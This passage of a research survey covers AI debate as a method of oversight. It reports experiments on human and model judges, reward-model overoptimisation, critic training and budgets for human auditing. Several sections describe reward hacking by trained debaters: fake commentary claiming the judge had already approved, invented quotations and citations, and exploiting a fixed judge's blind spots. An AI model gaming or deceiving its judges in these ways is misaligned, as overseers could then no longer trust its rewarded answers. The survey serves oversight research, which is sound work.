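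The researchers took four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, over six turns. The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments in each of four persuasive styles aimed at known weaknesses in human judgment. They applied every style to both the true and the false side, in two versions, which gave 64 manipulated debates and four unmanipulated ones. Applying each style to both sides separates the effect of the style from the effect of being right.

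Each participant judged one debate. After excluding 31 people who failed a comprehension check or read implausibly fast, the researchers had 369 verdicts. The manipulation moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant by itself. Measuring each style as precisely as the overall effect would take roughly four times as many people, which would still cost only around $7,000 at about $5 per participant.

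Speaking order had a larger effect than any style. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the true side spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write simultaneously because earlier evidence suggested that taking turns favoured the second speaker, so which speaker benefits may depend on the format. Participants who identified the manipulated side chose it less often than the others did (48 against 63 per cent), but only 30 per cent identified it.

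The 8.6 points may not apply directly to training. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it had changed the verdict of at least one of six language models and had pushed none of them the other way, so every manipulation was already known to work on some judge. They told the debaters which style to use, and did not test whether debaters would discover such styles through training. The participants were online workers who did barely better than chance overall, and better judges might resist more. However, tailoring the arguments to the individual judge might have made them more effective, and the researchers did not do this.

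A model that imitated these participants perfectly would also give the manipulated side about 8.6 points more, and its measured agreement with people would be very high. The bias would have come from the participants, but debaters could practise exploiting it much faster against the model than against human judges. To check whether imitation has made the bias worse, researchers can show the model both versions of each debate and compare its shift with the human one. A shift of 9 points would mean the model has copied people, while 25 would mean it has a larger bias than they do. Once the human figure exists, the comparison costs almost nothing, because the model can process thousands of such pairs.

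People and language models seem to share some of these biases, since debates screened for their effect on models also affected people. If so, replacing human verdicts with those of a prompted judge would not remove these shared biases.

### Allowing for errors in unknown places

Some systematic errors will escape every test. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes changing the rules of debate so that the result doesn't depend on any small set of human judgments. Alice still argues for a claim and Bob against it, but Bob may now overrule the judge's answers to up to a fraction ε of the questions. With ideal play, Alice wins only if her argument would survive errors in any fraction ε of the answers, so nobody has to know which answers are wrong.

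Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 studies support a drug, and a judge who assesses each study would find that 66 do. Bob would have to overturn 17 of those assessments, about 17 per cent of the 99, to destroy the majority. If people are wrong about 15 per cent of studies, he can overturn at most 14, and Alice still wins. A model trained to imitate the judge that disagrees with people on another 10 per cent could be wrong about as many as 25 per cent, which would let Bob overturn 24 and defeat Alice's correct argument. The model might instead correct some human mistakes, but anyone who wants to guarantee that Alice wins has to assume that the two error rates add up. An argument that needs all 99 assessments to be right would fail at either 15 or 25 per cent.

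This example measures ε over the 99 assessments. If ε is instead a fraction of all the questions people normally answer, those 99 are a negligible part of the total, and Bob could overrule every one. A commenter on the post raises essentially this objection, with the example of a judge who can say whether any computer program will eventually stop. Bob can reject all the answers that bear on one program, because they are a tiny share of the answers about programs in general.

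Bob also can't list every answer he would overrule. The post suggests freezing a copy of him before the debate and asking the copy whether to overrule the answer each time a question reaches the judge. Random checks would show whether the copy overrules too often. The copy would need to have thought through very many questions in advance, and the post leaves that problem open.

Another issue raised in the comments is how to verify ε for questions with no known answers. One suggestion is to pay for better answers to a sample of questions, for example from teams of experts with more time, and compare them with the ordinary answers. Another is to raise ε until training stops making progress, then lower it slightly. The second method bases the safety margin on what still allows training to progress, and its proposer admits that this isn't ideal.

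### What juries add and what they cost

In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, a talk on overseeing AI agents, Voudouris argues that debaters can steer towards a judge's blind spots and proposes juries as a partial remedy. A jury helps if its members make fairly unrelated errors, but voting can make the result worse if they share a bias.

Both effects follow from Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority votes. If each judge independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right about a debate, the majority of a three-judge jury is right 78 per cent of the time, and the majority of a seven-judge jury 87 per cent. If each judge has a 40 per cent chance, the figures are 35 per cent for three judges and 29 per cent for seven.

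A model that picks the likeliest human verdict behaves like a very large jury of the people it learned from. In the earlier example, where nine people in ten judge most debates correctly but only four in ten judge the rest correctly, accuracy changes with the number of judges as follows:

| Judge | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One person | 85% |
| Majority of three | 91% |
| Majority of seven | 93% |
| Model that always picks the majority verdict | 90% |

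The small juries do best because they remove most of the noise and still sometimes get the misleading debates right, while the model removes all the noise but gets every misleading debate wrong.

Evidence from real juries is more modest. With Carro and colleagues' weighted voting, which gives more confident judges more weight, human accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. A plain majority vote reached 62.5 per cent after the debate. The researchers calculated these figures by combining verdicts they had already collected. The percentages are consistent with 72 group decisions, which would mean the two methods differ by only two decisions after the debate. The same pool of judges working alone were right 61.3 per cent of the time, which is a fairer baseline than accuracy before the debate. Compared with that, majority voting adds about one percentage point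 and weighted voting about four.

A jury of three reduces the number of debates that training needs, but not by enough to make up for tripling the pay per debate. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, the majority's advantage over chance is 1 + 2*p*(1 − *p*) times that of one judge, or at most 1.5 times. The number of debates needed falls by the square of this factor, which is at most 2.25. For judges who are right 84 per cent of the time, it falls by a factor of only 1.6, so the same training signal costs almost twice as much. When wages are the main expense and the errors are random, it is cheaper to use one judge on each of many debates. Juries make more sense when each debate is expensive to generate, or when jurors have different biases that a single judge would pass on.

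Adding models to a jury costs far less than adding people. If a machine verdict costs three cents, two extra model judges on each of the 256,000 debates in the illustrative run add about $15,000, compared with $5.1 million for two extra people. But models' errors tend to overlap. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models on deciding whether answers were correct. The best of ten three-model juries scored 89.61 per cent, and the best single model scored 89.55. The strongest judges shared most of their mistakes, so tripling the computing improved accuracy very little. Carro and colleagues likewise found no reliable gain from enlarging a panel of models from three to seven.

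Letting the models discuss their verdicts could make those verdicts worse. In panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge in the minority often gave in to the majority. In panels of three, minority judges whose instructions contained true beliefs gave up the correct answer 25.8 per cent of the time, while those with false beliefs adopted it only 17.7 per cent of the time. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. The mixed panels also differed in the demographic characters assigned to the judges, so the benefit may not have come from mixing models.

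These results suggest building a jury of imitated judges from different underlying models. Their errors of fit should overlap less than those of several copies of one model, so voting could remove some of the error that imitation adds, but not the biases that all the judges learned from the same human verdicts.

Human juries are most affordable in the agreement test, where only the disputed debates need more judges. Adding two people to all 384 debates would cost $7,680, but adding them to only the 38 disputed ones would cost $760. If both agree with the model, the first judge was probably wrong. If both agree with the first judge, the model probably was. If they split, the debate may be hard for people to judge.

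## What happens when debaters are trained against an imperfect judge

An agreement test measures a judge on the debates that exist when someone runs the test. Training then shifts the debates toward whatever the judge rewards. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore produce very different debaters, depending on whether the debaters can learn to exploit the errors.

### Random errors, systematic errors and search

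Suppose that a new way of arguing would win 52 per cent of debates before a perfect judge, and the old way 48. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes about 1,250 debates with each. If the judge flips one verdict in ten at random, the gap shrinks from 4 points to 3.2, and the comparison takes about 1,950 debates with each, or 1.6 times as many. If the judge flips 22 per cent, the new way still wins more often, but the gap is 2.2 points and the comparison takes nearly 4,000 debates with each, or 3.2 times as many. As in the cost estimate, flipping a share *e* of verdicts multiplies the gap by 1 − 2*e* and the number of debates by 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

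Now suppose one argument in a hundred cites an authority that doesn't exist, and the judge tends to believe it. Arguments with the false citation win 90 per cent of the time and arguments without it win 50. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the odds that a debater uses some habit by

*e*^(η × Δ)

where Δ is the extra chance of winning that the habit brings, η sets the size of each update, and *e* is here the mathematical constant 2.718. If η is 0.1, the false citation spreads from 1 per cent of arguments to half of them in about 115 steps. A good habit that starts out equally rare, such as checking the arithmetic, and adds 10 points to the win rate has by then reached only 3 per cent. The verdict is the only thing that distinguishes the two habits during training, and it favours the false citation. An agreement test on 384 debates before training would have included about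 four debates with such a citation, too few to attract attention.

Errors much rarer than this can still do damage, because training involves search. If a judge wrongly accepts 2 per cent of bad arguments, and its errors are independent, a debater who tries 64 bad arguments has a 73 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of finding at least one that the judge accepts.

| Share of bad arguments the judge accepts | 1 attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
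|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 15% | 73% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% | 23% |

To keep the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds down to 2 per cent, the judge could accept only about one bad argument in 3,200. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but in practice 64 variations on one argument may all fail together. Once a debater finds a bad argument that the judge accepts, though, training makes similar arguments more likely.

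The table assumes that the judge accepts the same 2 per cent of arguments every time it reads them. If it instead accepts any bad argument on 2 per cent of readings, taking the majority of eight votes solves the problem, because five or more would be wrong in only about two of every ten million debates. A developer can tell which kind of error a judge makes by having it read the same debates repeatedly.

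### A fixed judge of handwritten digits

In a small experiment on handwritten digits in the 2018 debate paper, debaters found a judge's weak points. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognise a digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels, and it was right 59.4 per cent of the time. They then kept the classifier fixed and used it as the judge. An honest player claimed the true digit and a liar claimed a false one. The players took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the player whose digit the classifier scored higher won.

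With six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9 per cent of images, although the liar could try all nine false digits on each image and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, the classifier's accuracy was 48.2 per cent and the honest player won 85.2 per cent of the time. In these games the liar had to name a digit at the start. Without that rule, any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4 per cent.

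A search program chose both players' moves, without any learning. It simulated 10,000 continuations per move and consulted the judge directly, which approximates debaters who have trained against that judge for a very long time. The classifier's mistakes on random pixels were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9.

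Irving and colleagues attributed this to the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels. The best evidence against an 8 is an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke, and the honest player wasn't allowed to show one. Debate removed most of the errors, and those that remained followed a pattern created by the game's rules. Training the judge further might have done little to fix them, but allowing players to reveal empty pixels probably would have helped. The experiment is encouraging for debate with an error-prone judge, but players couldn't lie about the pixels they revealed, and the experimenters decided in advance which player would be honest.

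### Overoptimised reward models

The most careful measurements of heavy optimisation against a learned judge come from models that score single answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label pairs of answers, then trained smaller models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict those labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller models. Because scoring an answer with the gold model cost almost nothing, they could track both scores throughout. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

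They describe the gold score *R* as a function of *d*, the distance between the optimised model and the original. (Precisely, *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.) For reinforcement learning,

*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

and for best-of-*n* selection, in which the model writes *n* answers and the small reward model picks one,

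*R* = *d*(α − β*d*).

The constant α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly the small model's errors pull it down later. With best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance at which the score peaks under that method. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, best-of-*n* would peak at a *d* of 2.5, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-*n* formula to selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

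Several of their findings are relevant to training a judge. More training data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and training on the same comparisons four times was no substitute for having four times as many. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out data are about equally robust to optimisation, which would make held-out loss a useful warning sign. A larger language model did not overoptimise more than a smaller one. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point only had the same effect as stopping training earlier.

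They also show that random error alone can't produce the fall. Suppose the small model's score is the true score *X* plus independent noise *Z*, both normally distributed. The expected true gain is then the apparent gain multiplied by

Var(*X*) ÷ (Var(*X*) + Var(*Z*)).

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the true scores, 80 per cent of the apparent gain is real, and pushing the score higher always helps. The gold score fell in this experiment, so the errors must have been of another kind, such as errors that get larger on unusual answers. The gold model always marked its higher-scoring answer as preferred, so the labels contained no random errors, and the harm came from what the small models had failed to learn.

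*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. In those experiments, correcting for the length of answers did not remove the overoptimisation and may have made it worse, which suggests that length, the best-known bias, is not the only one.

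Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much the amount of human data limits the gain. In their simplified model, the improvement in true score can't exceed

σ√(2 min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the permitted KL divergence from the original model, σ is the spread of true scores and *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once *K* is well above the logarithm, moving further from the original model brings no more real improvement and risks overoptimisation. A similar law holds when the labels are noisy. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, the square-root-of-log form fitted well across different model sizes and noise levels.

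If this law applied to debates, collecting more human verdicts would bring diminishing returns. Raising the number from 5,000 to 50,000 would increase the maximum gain by 12 per cent if *p* is 1 and by 22 per cent if *p* is 0.01. At $10 each, the extra 45,000 verdicts would cost $450,000. But the theory assumes that the quality of one answer can't be used to predict the quality of another, whereas a judge that has learned to recognise a bad argument can apply that to debates it has never seen. Unlike all of these experiments, debate also has an opponent who gains by exposing the judge's mistakes.

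### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in August 2026 in which Alice, the generator, writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem and Bob, the critic, argues that it is wrong. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class plays both roles, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is the judge. For example, if six of the judge's eight votes accept Alice's final answer, she receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25. In a comparison run, the same judge votes on Alice's solution without hearing from a critic.

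Both runs used the answer key only to measure accuracy, while a third run trained on it directly. On its own, the judge model solved 66.7 per cent of the held-out problems. Alice's accuracy started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the run the judge was assessing a debater that was better at maths than it was.

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. With a critic, her reward rose less, and her accuracy levelled off near its peak.

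Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent with the judge alone, 74.7 with debate and 77.3 with the answer key, so debate recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the key. This gain is fairly small and rests on few runs. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs, which differed in word limit and instructions, and compared them with three runs without a critic and one with the key. They calculate a 99.87 per cent probability that debate had the higher peak, but note that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

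How each method performed after its peak matters more, because the researchers could locate the peak only with the answer key. On a task without an answer key, a developer would see the reward still rising and keep training past the best point. If a method stays near its peak, the developer doesn't need to know when to stop.

They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are correct. It is more informative than accuracy here because a judge that approves nearly everything is about 75 per cent accurate if three-quarters of Alice's answers are right, but its coefficient is close to 0. The coefficient fell steadily during training without a critic, but stayed stable for much longer under debate.

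When there was no critic, Alice also began adding commentary written as though the judge or a satisfied opponent had already approved her answer. This commentary appeared in about 90 per cent of her solutions when training was 30 per cent complete, and in nearly all of them by 60 per cent. She also relied on authoritative language and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank to about 500 words and became more superficial. Under debate, the fake commentary did not become common, although Alice still took unjustified shortcuts.

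The simple model from earlier suggests why an opponent would have this effect. If a false citation raises Alice's chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent, false citations become dominant within 115 steps. If Bob usually exposes them and her chance rises only to 55 per cent, this takes about 920 steps, by which time a habit that adds 10 points to her chance of winning will have become far more common. Kenton and colleagues don't claim to know the actual mechanism, or why debate didn't reach the accuracy that the answer key produced.

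A further run used a fifth of the training problems. The smaller set reduced accuracy on new problems, but the debaters' skill at convincing the judge carried over better than their mathematics did. The researchers' explanation is that the judge's weaknesses are much the same from problem to problem, whereas each kind of problem needs its own mathematics. Debaters could therefore learn an exploit from a few debates in which it works and use it on all kinds of problems.

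### What stability costs

Training two players at once was less stable, so the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter of the comparison run's. Only about half of each batch trained Alice to write solutions, and the rest trained Bob to criticise them. If progress depended only on the size and number of updates, Alice would need up to eight times as many steps. This is a rough upper estimate because learning algorithms adjust for such changes in different ways, but debate did take more steps to reach its peak.

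Slower, steadier training takes more steps, which strengthens the financial case for a machine judge. If the illustrative run of 256,000 debates had to be four times as long, the cost of human judging would rise from $2.6 million to $10.2 million, while machine judging at three cents a verdict would rise from about $7,700 to $31,000.

Kenton and colleagues looked for simpler ways to prevent reward hacking and didn't find one. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking than showing it one, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Asking Alice to write in short numbered steps lowered her peak accuracy and made it decline faster afterwards. In preliminary runs, debates against a critic that didn't learn did no better than having no critic.

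This last result conflicts with the work of Gould and colleagues, who simulated training by picking the best of several attempts. They found that a critic helped but that optimising the critic as well added little. The results may differ because reinforcement learning can gradually produce arguments that Alice's original model would almost never have written, so the critic has to learn too. Picking the best of several attempts can only find arguments that the original model might have written, which a fixed critic may be able to handle. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

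### A weaker judge and an extra turn

To see how much depends on the judge, the researchers weakened it by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. Reward hacking then began sooner. They compared three formats with this judge: Alice alone, Alice followed by Bob, and a third in which Alice also replies to Bob. The judge's verdicts stayed most accurate when Alice replied and least accurate when she argued alone, and Alice's accuracy followed the same order.

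With the reply, the weakened judge produced almost the same accuracy as the ordinary judge did without it. The ordinary judge gained nothing from the reply because its verdicts were already stable. Verdicts also worsened at a similar rate in the two cases, although the weakened judge started lower, and Kenton and colleagues suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level. That would be a problem for a developer who chooses a judge by an agreement test, which measures only the starting level.

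The arguments themselves were less reassuring. When arguing to the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem, and Alice used her reply to attack Bob, using many capital letters. Her original solutions still improved. Kenton and colleagues point out in their post about the experiment that a developer would keep only Alice's first answer, so they mostly don't mind what Bob does as long as it makes that answer better. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts.

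This aim is more modest than that of the 2018 proposal, in which both debaters would tell the truth at equilibrium. It is reasonable if good answers are all the developer wants. But a critic that invents flaws helps only while the judge can tell its real objections from its false ones.

### When the critic wins too easily

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, Bob won almost every debate by writing long critiques, which also made Alice's accuracy collapse. Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes and can adapt to it, while she has to prepare for any objection he might raise. The researchers limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and reduced Bob's reward when he went over. With the 150-word limit, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though Alice's accuracy held steady.

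The 150-word limit may leave too little room to explain a subtle mistake. The researchers expect that, with current models and protocols, debaters will hack the judge unless the rules restrict them. A developer has to find suitable restrictions by trial and error, and without an answer key it would be hard to tell whether a restriction had worked.

Instructions only weakly restrict debaters during training. The standard instructions told Bob to confirm correct solutions and criticise only flaws that mattered. He often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, because conceding reduced his reward. Reward could also override bad instructions. When the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers convincingly, training brought her back to about the same peak accuracy as before. They call this a mild test, because a model with a learned tendency to deceive might be harder to correct.

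### Which way the errors go

These outcomes can be compared by how much expected reward Alice gains from being right. If the judge accepts right answers with probability *a* and wrong ones with probability *b*, that gain is *a* − *b*. For random errors at rate *e*, it is again 1 − 2*e*. The invented figures below show how different failures affect it.

| State of the judge | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Reward for being right |
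|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors at 10% | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Alice has learned to exploit it | 98% | 90% | 0.08 |
| Bob has learned to exploit it | 30% | 5% | 0.25 |
| Bob wins almost every time | 5% | 5% | 0 |

A judge that rejects most correct answers can still teach Alice to be right, as in the third row. On an easy task where nine answers in ten are right, that judge would be wrong about nearly two-thirds of them, but Alice would still be more likely to win by being right. If Bob wins no matter what Alice writes, she can't learn anything from the results.

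The third row may help to explain the results of Wells and colleagues, whose experiment Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. Wells and colleagues also trained one model as both generator and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. The critic spoke last and gained only when the judge rejected a solution. The generator became more accurate, but the critic learned to make harsh, spurious objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

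The accuracy figures are hard to compare because the two set-ups differed. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of their problems, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Some of the improvement could have come from using that space better. Kenton and colleagues chose harder problems so that their model had room to improve, adjusted every part of the model during training, and limited the critic's length. Their judge stayed reliable for longer, but their preliminary runs without that limit failed in much the same way.

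*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, reports the opposite pattern, with judges mostly erring by accepting wrong answers. Its experiments, on programming and logic problems, involved no training, so the critic had not learned to win. It was free to endorse the solution, whereas Wells and colleagues' critic had learned that only rejections were rewarded. When the untrained critic was wrong, it had usually endorsed a bad answer.

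So the direction of the judge's errors seems to depend on which model has been trained against it. Untrained judges tend to accept too much, a generator trained without an opponent makes the judge accept even more, and a critic rewarded when the judge rejects a solution pushes it towards rejection. One exception is Claude Opus 4.5, an untrained judge in the May study, which tended to reject correct solutions when it saw them without any argument and improved under debate mainly by accepting more of them.

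Accepting a wrong answer is usually the worse error for training, according to the same study, because it rewards flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right answer only withholds a reward. The difference is less clear when the training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem, as most do. If the judge rejects a careful correct solution and accepts a careless correct one, training favours the careless one.

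Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five pairs of models tested. In those three, the share of wrong answers accepted fell by between 7.3 and 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers rejected stayed about the same. According to the paper, debate succeeds only if the critic is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the pairs that failed. One judge, gpt-oss-20B, began to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. It verified the solution for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one.

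Debate also helps less when the judge is better. When the researchers replaced one judge with a larger model from the same family, debate's advantage over a single advocate fell from 14 points to 3.3 (on a measure that weights right and wrong answers equally), because the larger model did much better without a critic than the smaller one had.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account that adds a set of mathematics problems, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude that debate helps when the weak judge is above some threshold of capability. Kenton and colleagues' finding that a weaker judge gained more from an extra turn seems to contradict this, but their judge was a capable model prevented from thinking at length. It may still have been able to follow an argument, which a much smaller model might not be.

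The studies also differ on whether replies are useful. In the May experiments, almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further exchanges hardly changed the verdicts. Replies could still be useful in training. Inventing a flaw is riskier for Bob if he knows that Alice can answer him, but that risk only matters once he can learn from losing.

### Applying the results to an imitated judge

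All these 2026 experiments used prompted judges, but debaters can search for flaws in the same way in a model trained on human verdicts, if the model stays fixed while they learn. Its weaknesses then stay fixed too, and the debaters can test them hundreds of thousands of times. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any unchanging source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something in the training counteracts this.

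Gao and colleagues' reward models are closer to a model trained to imitate a judge, because they learned to predict another judge's choices. Their gold model stands in for people, so the falling curve represents a decline in human approval of the trained model's answers. It doesn't show whether those people were right. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons probably applies less well today, because those reward models started from much weaker language models than a developer would now use.

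Some exploits would have to change to work on a person, who would probably become suspicious of a solution that announces the judge's approval halfway through. A model trained on human verdicts might not reproduce that suspicion, because ordinary debates contain no such text and so provide no verdicts on it to learn from. Its judgment of the passage would then depend on training that preceded the human verdicts, so it could be as vulnerable to this kind of exploit as a prompted model.

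An imitated judge may be easier for debaters to exploit if it doesn't reason before answering. The ordinary judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment worked through each solution in writing. The imitated judge that Arnesen and colleagues built gave its verdict as the probability of a debater's name, with no written reasoning, which makes it more like the weakened judge. If the comparison holds, a reply from Alice might be worth including with an imitated judge, even though it added nothing with a prompted judge that reasoned in writing first.

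The tasks also differ. A judge of mathematics can ignore both debaters and work out the answer, which may explain some of the stability in these experiments. Kenton and colleagues warn that where no objective answer exists, a language model may find it much harder to tell persuasive argument from sound reasoning. People presumably have the same difficulty, and a model trained on their verdicts would copy it. It is also uncertain whether such a model would meet the condition that the judge must check the critic's claims. People may have reached their verdicts by checking, but the model learns only the verdicts, and it could predict many of them from which debater sounded more confident.

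The two studies closest to using an imitated judge do not settle these questions. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's mistaken beliefs but not those of the models, which is a reason to doubt that results with prompted judges apply to human ones. In Arnesen and colleagues' study, training debaters to win raised the imitated judge's accuracy, but that run used only about 20,000 verdicts in two stages. Kenton and colleagues' comparison run also improved at first, so a gain in a short run is weak evidence that the judge would have stayed accurate in a long one.

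## Spending a limited human budget during training

A model trained only once to imitate the human judge goes out of date, because the debaters keep learning arguments that are absent from its training data. A developer who spends the whole human budget before the run has no way to notice when the model starts rewarding bad arguments. Keeping some of the budget for later means deciding which debates people should judge and how to use their verdicts.

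### The reward predictor of 2017

The problem is older than debate training. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught software to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing it the score. People watched pairs of clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, gave every moment a score, and its training fitted those scores to people's choices through the formula

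*P*(first clip preferred) = e^*R*₁ ÷ (e^*R*₁ + e^*R*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total scores of the two clips. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random one time in ten, so the predicted probability could never exceed 95 per cent. Three processes ran side by side. The software practised to raise its predicted score, people compared clips of its latest behaviour, and the predictor kept learning from all the comparisons so far.

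With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the real score. The Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results matched ordinary training on some games but not others. Each comparison took three to five seconds, so a task needed between half an hour and five hours of human time. People saw less than 1 per cent of what the software did.

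Christiano and colleagues then tried collecting all the comparisons at the start, using labels simulated from the real score. The predictor learned only part of what mattered, and the software sometimes behaved bizarrely. In Pong, the software learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and the two sides hit the ball back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely. The researchers concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

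Human judgments cost much more in debate training than they did in earlier training on Atari games. In 2017, five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36 and the computing for an Atari run cost about $25, so reducing the number of labels further would have saved little. A 20-minute debate verdict takes about 300 times as long as a comparison of clips, and 5,500 verdicts at $10 each would cost $55,000.

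The 2017 schedule may not suit debate either. The researchers asked for comparisons half as often each time the number of completed training steps doubled. In a run of 1,000 steps, this schedule would leave only about a tenth of the comparisons for the second half, when debaters have had the most practice at finding the judge's weaknesses.

### Auditing a random share of debates

The simplest way to use the reserve is to repeat the agreement test on randomly chosen debates throughout the run. Auditing 1 per cent of the 256,000 debates in the illustrative run, an average of 2.56 per training step, takes about 853 hours and costs $25,600.

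Suppose a share *x* of debates contains an exploit, meaning a way of arguing that wins through the judge's errors. The chance that *n* audits all miss it is (1 − *x*)^*n*, so a 95 per cent chance of sampling it takes

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *x*)

audits.

| Share of debates with the exploit | Audits needed | Training steps | Steps if people recognise it half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 23 | 46 |
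| 1% | 299 | 117 | 234 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,170 | 2,340 |

The last column matters because reading a debate with an exploit in it doesn't help if the exploit fools the reader too. Even a correct human verdict may go unnoticed. If the model and people normally disagree on one debate in ten, 59 audits will include about six ordinary disagreements, and someone has to read all the disagreements to notice that an exploit caused one of them. A developer who watches only the agreement rate will take longer to notice, because a fall from 90 to 85 per cent takes about 200 audits, or 80 steps, to reach two standard errors.

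The false citation in the earlier example spread from 1 per cent of arguments to half of them in about 115 steps. At 2.56 audits a step, there is a 95 per cent chance that a person has read at least one example by about step 44, when 5 or 6 per cent of debates contain it. That leaves about 70 steps to act before it reaches half of arguments. An exploit that earned less reward would spread more slowly and take longer to find, though it would also do less damage in the meantime.

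Random audits can reveal any error that a person recognises, including one that nobody thought to look for. Of these methods, only random audits directly measure agreement on the current debates. They are slow to find rare exploits, and they can't find exploits that work equally well on people.

### Sending people the debates on which models disagree

Most random audits only confirm the model's verdict. To avoid paying for these, a developer can train several judge models and show people the debates on which the models' verdicts differ. Christiano and colleagues did this with three predictors, each trained on a different random sample of human comparisons between pairs of clips. They drew ten times as many pairs as people would see and kept those on which the predictions differed most. On some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

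More recent papers report large savings in labels. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated a reward model and a language model together as new labels arrived, and used the reward model's uncertainty to guide exploration. With fewer than 20,000 labels, they matched ordinary training on 200,000 labels collected in advance. They extrapolate to a thousandfold saving at a million labels. The measured tenfold saving came from several changes at once, so better selection may explain only part of it. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, got comparable or better results with as little as a sixth of the labelled data by choosing which answers to compare.

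Researchers disagree about which comparisons are most useful. The new methods in *ActiveUltraFeedback* favour pairs that probably differ widely in quality, while *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, because those are the most ambiguous. Clear contrasts are good examples for fine-tuning a language model, whereas near-ties help a reward model learn the point at which people's preference switches. A model trained to imitate the judge is a kind of reward model, so near-ties seem more useful for training it. But a rule that selects close debates may miss those won by an exploit, such as one where the judge is 90 per cent sure that the debater who invented a citation is right.

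The savings may also shrink when the labels come from many people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) mainly used simulated labels. With crowd-sourced labels, none of its methods did better with selected comparisons than with random ones, and none predicted people's preferences well. One possible reason is that people disagree about the same cases the models disagree about. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, suggests choosing the person along with the comparison, since annotators differ in reliability and expertise. In debate, a dispute about the design of a drug trial could go to a statistician.

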